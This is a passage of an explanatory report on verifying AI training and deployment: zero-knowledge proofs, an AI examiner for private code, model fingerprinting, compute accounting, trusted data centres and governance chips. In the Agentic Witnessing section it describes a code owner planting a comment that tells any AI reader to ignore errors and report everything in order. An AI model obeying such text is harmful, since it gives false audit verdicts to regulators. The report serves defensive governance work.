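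Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, is a bigger problem because the model produces the data during training, so the developer cannot hash it in advance. Companies increasingly rely on reinforcement learning for their most capable models, so a verified transcript may leave out the stage where a model gained some of its most important abilities.

Later researchers have looked for more general tests. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) proposes that the examiner search for artificial data that could approximately reproduce the reported training. The best match should look like real data if the record is genuine, and unnatural if the developer fabricated it. This single test could catch several kinds of forgery, including types the examiner had not anticipated.

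These methods alone do not keep the data secret, because the examiner needs the data, code and weights. The examiner also needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The examiner could hold only the hashes, and the developer would supply the matching files inside the cluster.

### What a zero-knowledge proof can show

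A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove a claim about its secret files without showing them to the examiner. The developer would publish cryptographic commitments to the files, run the computation and attach a proof that the result came from those files. The examiner could check the proof, typically in seconds, and would learn nothing about the files except that the claim is true.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three kinds of proof. A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input. A proof of training shows that the developer updated the weights correctly using the committed data. An audit proof shows that the training or the finished model has some agreed property, such as a certain score on the examiner's texts.

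To produce a proof, software rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers. Some of the sums in a large model have an enormous number of terms, but a procedure called sumcheck lets the examiner check them without adding up the terms. In each round, the examiner sends a random number, the developer replies with a short formula, and the number of remaining terms halves. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A developer that started with a false total would almost certainly fail the check, because it could not predict the examiner's random numbers.

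Checking a proof takes little computation, but to produce one the developer has to account for every intermediate number in the original computation. Early systems therefore worked only on small models. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a company using ZkAudit (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) first proved that its committed weights came from training on a committed dataset. Auditors could then request the results of further calculations. Kaizen, another system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training iteration of VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

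Newer systems can handle language models. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) prove that single steps of fine-tuning were done correctly, for a low-compute method that changes only a small add-on to the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a model's score on texts that an auditor chooses. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a model generated a given text, and also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the model's weights.

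| System | What it proves | Largest model (parameters) | Reported speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriLoRA* | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds, depending on the model | Yes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations | Yes |
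| Sable | A text of 4,096 tokens, including the prompt | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | By default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens of input a second, in batches | Yes |

Xia and colleagues warn that figures like these are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different hardware, input lengths and levels of security. The FlashProve figures also come from Solberg, who developed a competing system. Even so, researchers have clearly demonstrated proofs of inference on much larger models than proofs of training.

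At 249 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would take about 29 days on one chip. A company might accept that for an important model. Training a leading model from scratch is much harder to prove, because the developer updates all the weights and uses far more data. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. A training run that cost $100 million would cost about $50 trillion to prove.

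### Limits of the newer proofs

zkLLMPoT lets a developer prove a model's score on test texts chosen by an auditor. It does not show what data the developer used for training, although its name refers to a "proof of training". The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. But the developer sees the texts, so the auditor cannot safely reuse them. An enclave is better for an evaluator that wants to keep its questions secret.

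Each Sable proof reveals a little about the calculation, so the system is not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, or a closed model whose auditor needs only a few proofs.

Its proofs also cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, since ordinary AI chips round results in ways that are hard to prove. For Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token was the same in this version and the original in 86.3 percent of cases. The proof would apply to the model customers use only if the developer offered them the whole-number version.

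Some researchers reduce the computation needed by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) checks only a sample of a model's layers and scaled to a model with 70 billion parameters, although that result comes from a single run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. The faster method relies on weaker assumptions, and its proofs must include some of the model's weights.

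Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to apply sampling to the training of leading models. The developer would commit to the data, starting weights and design before the run, and record hashes of intermediate results during it. An independent device would record traffic between the machines, so that the developer could not invent a run that never happened. The auditor would then choose which training steps the developer had to prove.

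They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves, and that a working demonstration is about 36 months away. The design excludes reinforcement learning and models that, like FlashProve's test model, use only some of their parameters for each token. They have not built the full system, and 13 problems remain open, so the design is best read as a research plan.

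A proof of every step from the starting weights to the finished model would stop a developer from cheating in a few segments, because the developer could not add undeclared data at any step. But it would not show what the committed data contained. A developer could prove that no document included two terms from an agreed list, since a computer can check that. Current proofs cannot establish whether a document would help someone grow a pathogen, because that requires judgement.

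### An AI examiner for private code

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) uses an AI model to make such judgements. The model runs an examiner program inside an enclave, reads the owner's private files and answers an outsider's questions. For AI training, the outsider might ask whether the code applies the filter the developer described, or whether it collects answers from a competitor's model.

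Before the examination begins, the owner hashes every file and sends the list of hashes to the examiner. The examiner can then list, search and open files, and it stops if a file does not match its hash. Each request and reply goes into a running record that both sides sign. The outsider receives only one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error.

An answer chosen from four options reveals at most 2 bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, far too few to reconstruct a program. But this limit applies to each session, and someone who held four sessions could in principle extract a 256-bit password. The owner would also need to limit the total across sessions.

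Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 published computer-science papers. A second AI model broke five broad questions down into simpler ones for the examiner. With the correct paper, the system concluded that the code fully implemented the described method in 18 cases, and found good evidence in 19 that it had produced the published results. With a randomly chosen wrong paper, it answered no to both questions every time. The audits with the correct papers took between 20 and 85 minutes.

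The other three questions were whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. None of these depends on the paper, so the answers should have been the same in both experiments, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron considers these borderline cases, but a regulator would not want a verdict on a safeguard to vary from run to run.

A coding assistant with full access to the files disagreed with 11 of the system's 105 answers. In one case, the system had judged a program complete, but the assistant found that the program's source files were empty. The assistant was also built on a Gemini model and could see the system's verdicts, so both may have made the same mistakes, which this comparison would not reveal.

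The experiments do not show that the files would stay secret, because Rowstron only simulated the enclave and the examiner sent file contents to Google's Gemini for analysis. A smaller model could run entirely inside an enclave, but it would probably make worse judgements.

The owner can also try to mislead the examiner, for example by adding a comment to the code that instructs any AI reading it to ignore errors and report that everything is in order. The examiner has to read the files, so the system cannot keep such text away from it. The system can only preserve evidence of the trick, since the owner has to plant the text before the files are hashed and then sign a record that includes it.

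That evidence is useful if someone later looks at it, but only the owner can decrypt the detailed log, and an outsider who had been tricked would have little reason to ask a court for access. Rowstron suggests asking the examiner whether it sees signs of manipulation, but planted text that misled the examiner may also make it answer that question wrongly. The reported tests did not include planted instructions.

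A developer could also submit clean code that it never used for training. The signed record shows which files the examiner read, but not whether those files produced the model. The outsider could check this by requiring the hashes of those files to appear in a verified training transcript.

### Whether one model derives from another

Investigators of theft or distillation need to know whether one model came from another. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived if someone made it by modifying another model's weights, for example by fine-tuning or compressing them. A distilled model may have entirely different weights and share only some of the original's behaviour. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats modification and distillation as separate problems.

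An examiner with access to the weights of both the original model and the suspected copy can look for similarities left over from a common origin. Outside a shared environment, the original's owner usually has full access to its own model but may be able to reach the suspected copy only through an API, in which case it has to compare the two models' outputs.

*TokenPrint* (2026) asks each model the same 250 questions and compares the models' lists of most likely tokens. The overlap is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share six tokens, the overlap is 6/14, or 43 percent. For models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the method narrowed the search for the parent to a small group of related models but could not reliably identify the exact one.

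Other methods have similar problems. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) notes that tests based on similar outputs are not always reliable. *Stemma* (2026) notes that results can change with the prompt, how a company runs the model, or further training. It reports better results from sorting each model's outputs into a fixed set of choices and comparing those. A match from any of these tests justifies further investigation, but is weak grounds for a penalty.

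Distillation is easier to prove if the owner marks its model's answers in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) builds on a method in which the model slightly favours tokens from a secret list. A model trained on those answers picks up a weaker version of the preference.

Suppose the list contains a quarter of all tokens and a suspected copy chooses from it 27 percent of the time over 10,000 tokens. If the choices are independent, the probability of an excess this large arising by chance is at most e^(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²), or about 1 in 3,000. This is strong evidence that the model learned from marked text, but the company may have collected that text unintentionally, because customers post AI-generated answers online.

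### A distillation dispute in a shared environment

In a dispute like Anthropic's with three Chinese developers, both sides could submit their models to a shared environment, where an examiner would compare the weights. This would give good evidence on whether one company had copied the other's model outright. If Anthropic had marked Claude's answers, the examiner could also test for the mark without either side seeing the other's weights.

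The examiner could learn more if software compared the accuser's logs with the accused company's training data and reported only the number of matches. The accused company might remove the disputed answers from its dataset first, but it would then need a training transcript consistent with the edited data.

The logs could also make up for the main weakness of the memory test. Choi and colleagues could not use it to find added data because they did not know which documents to test. In a distillation dispute, the suspected documents are the answers in the accuser's logs. The examiner could check whether the accused company's model had memorized those answers better than similar ones it could not have seen, and at which checkpoint the memorization appeared. Choi and colleagues did not test this use, and it might fail if the company had reworded the answers or used them only to grade its model's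 work.

Even a clear match would not show how much of the model's ability came from distillation. To measure that, someone would have to retrain the model without the disputed answers and compare the results. The accused company is best placed to do this, but unless a rule or agreement requires the experiment, the company has little reason to pay for one that might prove its accuser right.

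## Finding undeclared models and copies, and verification between rival states

An enclave tests the model a developer loads into it, embedded evaluators read the records a company gives them, and a training transcript covers the run the developer chose to record. None of these methods can show whether the developer has another model in a different building or whether a foreign intelligence service already has a copy, so inspectors also have to search for undeclared models and copies.

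### What makes a declaration complete

States that accept nuclear inspections declare their facilities and materials to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the declarations. Many proposals for AI copy this approach, with computer chips in place of nuclear material. A company would declare each job its chips performed, such as which server used which model to produce which output, and would supply hashes instead of the confidential data.

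Gloria Z separates three claims an inspector has to check. A declaration is accurate if the chips did the work it describes. It is compliant if that work was allowed, for instance because the company used only approved models. It is complete if it leaves nothing out.

Inspectors can discover hidden copies and secret training runs only by checking that a company's declaration is complete. A company could truthfully declare thousands of permitted jobs while training a forbidden model on chips it doesn't mention. Inspectors who checked only whether the declared jobs were real and permitted would find nothing wrong.

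Enclaves help much less with completeness. An attestation describes one virtual machine, a simulated computer that can share its hardware with others. The operator could run a different model in a second virtual machine on the same hardware. The two machines are isolated, so the first one's attestation cannot show that the second exists.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides completeness into two tasks. Inspectors have to account for everything that known data centres do, which is called compute accounting, and find any data centres that a state has hidden.

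### How much a small gap allows

Gloria Z gives an example of how accurate compute accounting has to be. A data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and its operator hides 1 percent of their use. The hidden use, 10^17 operations a second, would reach 10^24 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. That total is the strict threshold in a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

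The example assumes that the chips run at full speed; at 40 percent of that speed, the hidden run would take about 290 days. But data centres are getting larger, and 1 percent of 100,000 chips running at full speed would reach the threshold in under 12 days. To keep a hidden run below 10^24 operations for a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.3 percent of the use of 10,000 chips, or all but about 0.03 percent for 100,000.

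Retraining an existing model takes far less computing. The 6.9-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* models withstood 300 million tokens of retraining. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that much retraining would take about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which the hidden 1 percent could finish in about two minutes. Compute accounting might catch a state that secretly trains a large new model, but it has almost no chance of catching one that fine-tunes a stolen copy.

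### Counting and metering chips

The simplest remedy is to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors do this at data centres and install cameras to check that no chips leave. States could start immediately if they were willing to admit inspectors. They could also check a chip's location remotely by having it answer signals from servers around the world, because the response times limit how far the chip can be from each server. However, anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

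Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. A developer can spread one training run over many small sites, which are hard to find, whereas few companies can make advanced chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts the share made by the Taiwanese company TSMC at about 90 percent.

Any registry of computing clusters needs a minimum size, and clusters below it stay hidden. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a proposal to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed in Gloria Z's example, a cluster of exactly 16 would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. A hundred such clusters working together could do it in about a week if they lost no time exchanging data. In practice they would lose some, but probably not enough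 to make splitting the work this way useless to a determined state.

Inspectors also need to know what the registered chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms and finds that the most readily available evidence is the billing data cloud companies already collect, such as how many chips a customer used and for how long. These records do not cover companies or governments that run their own data centres, the most important case for verification between rival states.

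Power meters can help inspectors detect undeclared training in a data centre. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 150 kilowatts, which would be 1 percent of the power drawn by a 15-megawatt data centre. To notice a run of that size, inspectors would need to know how much power the declared work should use to within 1 percent, and Baker and colleagues list that estimate as an unsolved problem. Ansari writes that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

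Classifiers can combine power readings with network traffic and other signals to guess what a chip is doing. Ansari reports that they identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when nobody was trying to fool them. Even that accuracy may be too low if secret training runs are rare. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were secret training runs, and a classifier mislabeled 5 percent of those runs and 5 percent of the other jobs, it would catch nine or ten of the runs and raise about 500 false alarms.

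Random challenges make it harder for an operator to secretly run anything other than the declared model. An inspector asks a chip to do a calculation with part of the declared model's weights, within a time limit the chip can meet only if those weights are already in its fast memory. If the operator has replaced the declared model with another, the answer will arrive too late.

Recomputation addresses a different trick, in which the operator overstates how much computing its permitted jobs took and uses the difference to run a secret one. The inspector reruns a random sample of declared jobs and measures how much computing they need. The operator then has to keep its false accounts consistent with the reruns, the power readings and the network traffic.

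| Remedy | How ready it is |
|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Possible now if states admit inspectors (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Billing records | Deployable now (Ansari) |
| Classifying what chips do | Deployable now with a cooperative operator, near-term against one that cheats (Ansari) |
| Power metering | Deployable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work (Ansari); suitable sensors and models of expected power use still need work (Baker and colleagues) |
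| Recording network traffic between chips | Needs suitable devices and a method of analysing the data (Baker and colleagues) |
| Random challenges | Needs tests on leading models and in working data centres (Gloria Z) |
| Recomputation | Needs better tests for fake code and data, and probably trusted clusters (Baker and colleagues) |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Requires research, with no working prototype (Ansari) |

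Ansari calls a remedy "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research. The survey's ratings are based on published work, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious one. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms states would most need for a treaty are the least mature.

Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They describe six largely independent layers of verification and outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could evade the technical layers until research has progressed much further. The three layers that states could use soonest rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, so a secret project with a small, loyal staff could escape all three.

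### The mutually trusted data centre

To repeat one state's training jobs for a rival, the code, data and weights must be together on a machine that can run them, but the state that owns them will not send them to its rival. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that all parties trust to be secure enough not to leak what they run there. Each state would commit to its training records in advance. Its rival would choose samples to rerun in the centre, much as an examiner retrains sampled segments of a transcript, and would learn only whether the results matched.

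Neither state could build the centre alone, because the other would suspect a hidden transmitter that leaked its model weights, or chips rigged to approve false records. Baker and colleagues recommend small clusters that both sides can physically secure in tamper-proof enclosures. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order".

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which MIRI's technical governance team published in June 2026, places the examination inside the inspected state's own data centre. Each state brings its own machines, so the two don't need a computer they both trust.

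Simple recording devices called network taps monitor the cables that connect the AI servers to the outside. They hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspecting state. An optical splitter gives the inspected state an identical copy of everything the taps send, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the taps send nothing else. The taps don't send timestamps, because the last digits could carry a hidden message. The inspected state keeps the traffic itself and a list of the jobs it belonged to.

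Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random. The inspected state has to load the matching traffic into an isolated room in the same building, where each side's computer verifies the hashes, reruns the job and checks whether the rules allowed it. A verdict leaves the room only if the two computers agree. When there is no problem, the verdict can be as short as a list of the hashes checked, and confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

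Each state has to trust its own computer, the guards and inspectors, and a few optical parts simple enough for both sides to examine under a microscope. It does not have to trust the other side's chips. Cankaya considers this essential, because researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

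A missing file counts as a failed inspection, but a result that does not match is harder to handle because it could mean cheating, faulty equipment or an error in the checking software. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even one false alarm per million would give the two governments at least one case to investigate every day. The inspecting state could also cause a fault on purpose to gain information, since whether a verdict appears can reveal one bit. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults and a fixed procedure for investigating them, but leaves the details open.

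Random checks deter a state from cheating secretly if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 100 if caught, a detection rate just above 10 percent is enough. If it expects a secret model to give it a decisive military advantage worth 90, the rate has to exceed 90 percent. The usefulness of random checks therefore depends on how much states think they could gain by cheating.

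Nobody has built the full system, and Cankaya presents the design as a draft for others to criticise. The system depends on taps on every link between the monitored servers and the outside. A state with a second, unknown data centre could pass every check at the first.

### Chips built for governance

States could monitor AI chips as they run instead of re-examining work afterwards. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitors what goes in and out. Tampering with the enclosure disables the chip. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) lists rules that such processors could apply, including limits on the total operations in a training run and the size of the dataset, and a check that a developer is not using certain types of data.

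A FlexHEG could stop a forbidden training run in progress, whereas a trusted data centre can only detect it afterwards. But Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on the design, warn that a flaw planted in the system that licenses chips could let one group of states use this power to restrict another's chips. They suggest giving each device two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if the two disagree. As an example, they say this might raise the overhead from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost, which they do not think would make the proposal impractical.

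States would also have to oversee the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one in every thousand finished devices, down to detailed images of the chip. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, these tests would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of catching at least one. A state would need many compromised devices to train a large model in secret, so further checks could make the attempt quite risky. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and the tests would have a 0.1 percent chance of catching it.

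Estimates of how long FlexHEGs would take depend on the version. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. For mechanisms built into the chips themselves, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough chips had them, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Until then, states would also have to register older chips, because a government could otherwise train a forbidden model on its stockpile of them.

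The trusted data centre has no comparable schedule. Scher and Thiergart list it among the projects that states must start early, because most of the methods they survey need years of research. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, using parts already on the market, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, but these are design requirements rather than forecasts.

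A state that wanted an agreement soon would probably have to begin with chip counts, cameras and interviews, then add recomputation on existing hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, likewise finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would need major investment. Ansari warns that by the time governance chips are ready, chip-making may no longer be concentrated in so few companies, which would make both the chips and the registry harder to impose.

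### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two states whose agreement would matter most, held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed AI again in autumn 2026 but have not publicly taken up verification. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on talks held in September during trade negotiations. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that the two countries were discussing guardrails even as Trump publicly rejected them.

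Days later, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He also expected them to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

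Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC they had agreed that at least minimal guardrails were a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, HuffPost Greece reported.

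The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement would also be very hard to check, because an inspector who counted every chip in a country would not know whether an officer had approved a particular strike.

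An incident channel depends on governments choosing to report, so it reveals little that they want to hide. Exchanging test methods could be more useful in the long run. If two states agree on how to test a model, they have settled part of what a trusted data centre would later have to check, and they can reach that agreement without showing each other any secrets.

Chip policy is moving away from a shared registry. In the week of the summit, the American government tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If China catches up, inspectors will no longer be able to count most of the world's advanced chips by watching one supplier.

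### Confidential deployment

Some states and companies want a model's abilities but don't need to own its weights. Confidential deployment lets them run the model in a data centre of their choice while the weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside the protected hardware. It uses an enclave much as a secret test does, but keeps the enclave running so that the customer can query the model.

The developer first sends the customer an encrypted copy of the weights. The customer starts an enclave, and both sides use its attestation to check that it is running the agreed software, which must not pass the customer's questions to the developer. The developer releases the key to the enclave only after this check. The model then runs inside the enclave, and the customer receives only the answers.

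The agreed software can also enforce rules. Gloria Z suggests that it could screen every question for signs of misuse, admit only authorised users and keep a tamper-evident record of how much computing the model used. An outside inspector could verify that these checks were in place without reading anyone's conversations. Gomes worries that some countries will depend on foreign providers. Under this arrangement, those countries could keep their data at home, but the developer could still cut them off by refusing to issue a new key.

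Limits on the network connection give some protection if the enclave fails. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and very slow connections to the outside. The slow connections can carry text but not the data needed to join a large training run. They would also slow a thief, who at one megabyte a second would need more than 11 days to copy out the 1,000 gigabytes of a model with a trillion 8-bit weights. Guards would have to notice the copying within that time and also stop anyone from carrying the storage away.

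Confidential deployment makes distillation harder to detect. Anthropic built its case against the three Chinese companies from its own logs of accounts, payments and questions. A developer that cannot see a customer's questions has no such logs, so the customer can quietly collect answers to train another model. Software in the enclave could limit the number of answers or look for suspicious patterns, but a state that used the model heavily for legitimate work would need a generous limit.

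The customer also keeps the machine in its own building, so the arrangement depends on the hardware resisting attacks by its owner. That risk may be acceptable when the customer is a friendly government or a bank. Ansari's second survey, *Beyond Training* (2026), examined 20 ways to govern models in use and rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A developer would be unwise to send its most dangerous model to such a state, even in encrypted form.

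### Weights already published or stolen

Confidential deployment protects weights only while the developer controls every readable copy. Once someone has published or stolen a model, anyone who obtains it does not need a key and has no reason to use an enclave or declare any copies.

Compute accounting helps little because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights fits in the memory of 13 H100s, fewer than the 16 that MIRI's proposal would leave unregistered. Smaller models run on a single chip or a home computer. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors would probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but argue that a control system could govern the most powerful models. This is reasonable for models nobody has trained yet, but it does not apply to a powerful model whose weights have already leaked.

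Inspectors could search registered data centres for a stolen model by comparing hashes, but a thief could defeat this by changing a single weight. The comparison methods used in disputes over copying still work after more changes, but they require access to the model, which an owner who keeps it secret will not give inspectors.

A registry could limit how widely a thief uses a stolen model. Serving millions of people or running thousands of agents at once takes many chips, which inspectors would have a better chance of noticing. A group that only wanted the model's help with a weapon would need very few chips. To find that copy, governments would have to rely on intelligence agencies or an informant in the group.
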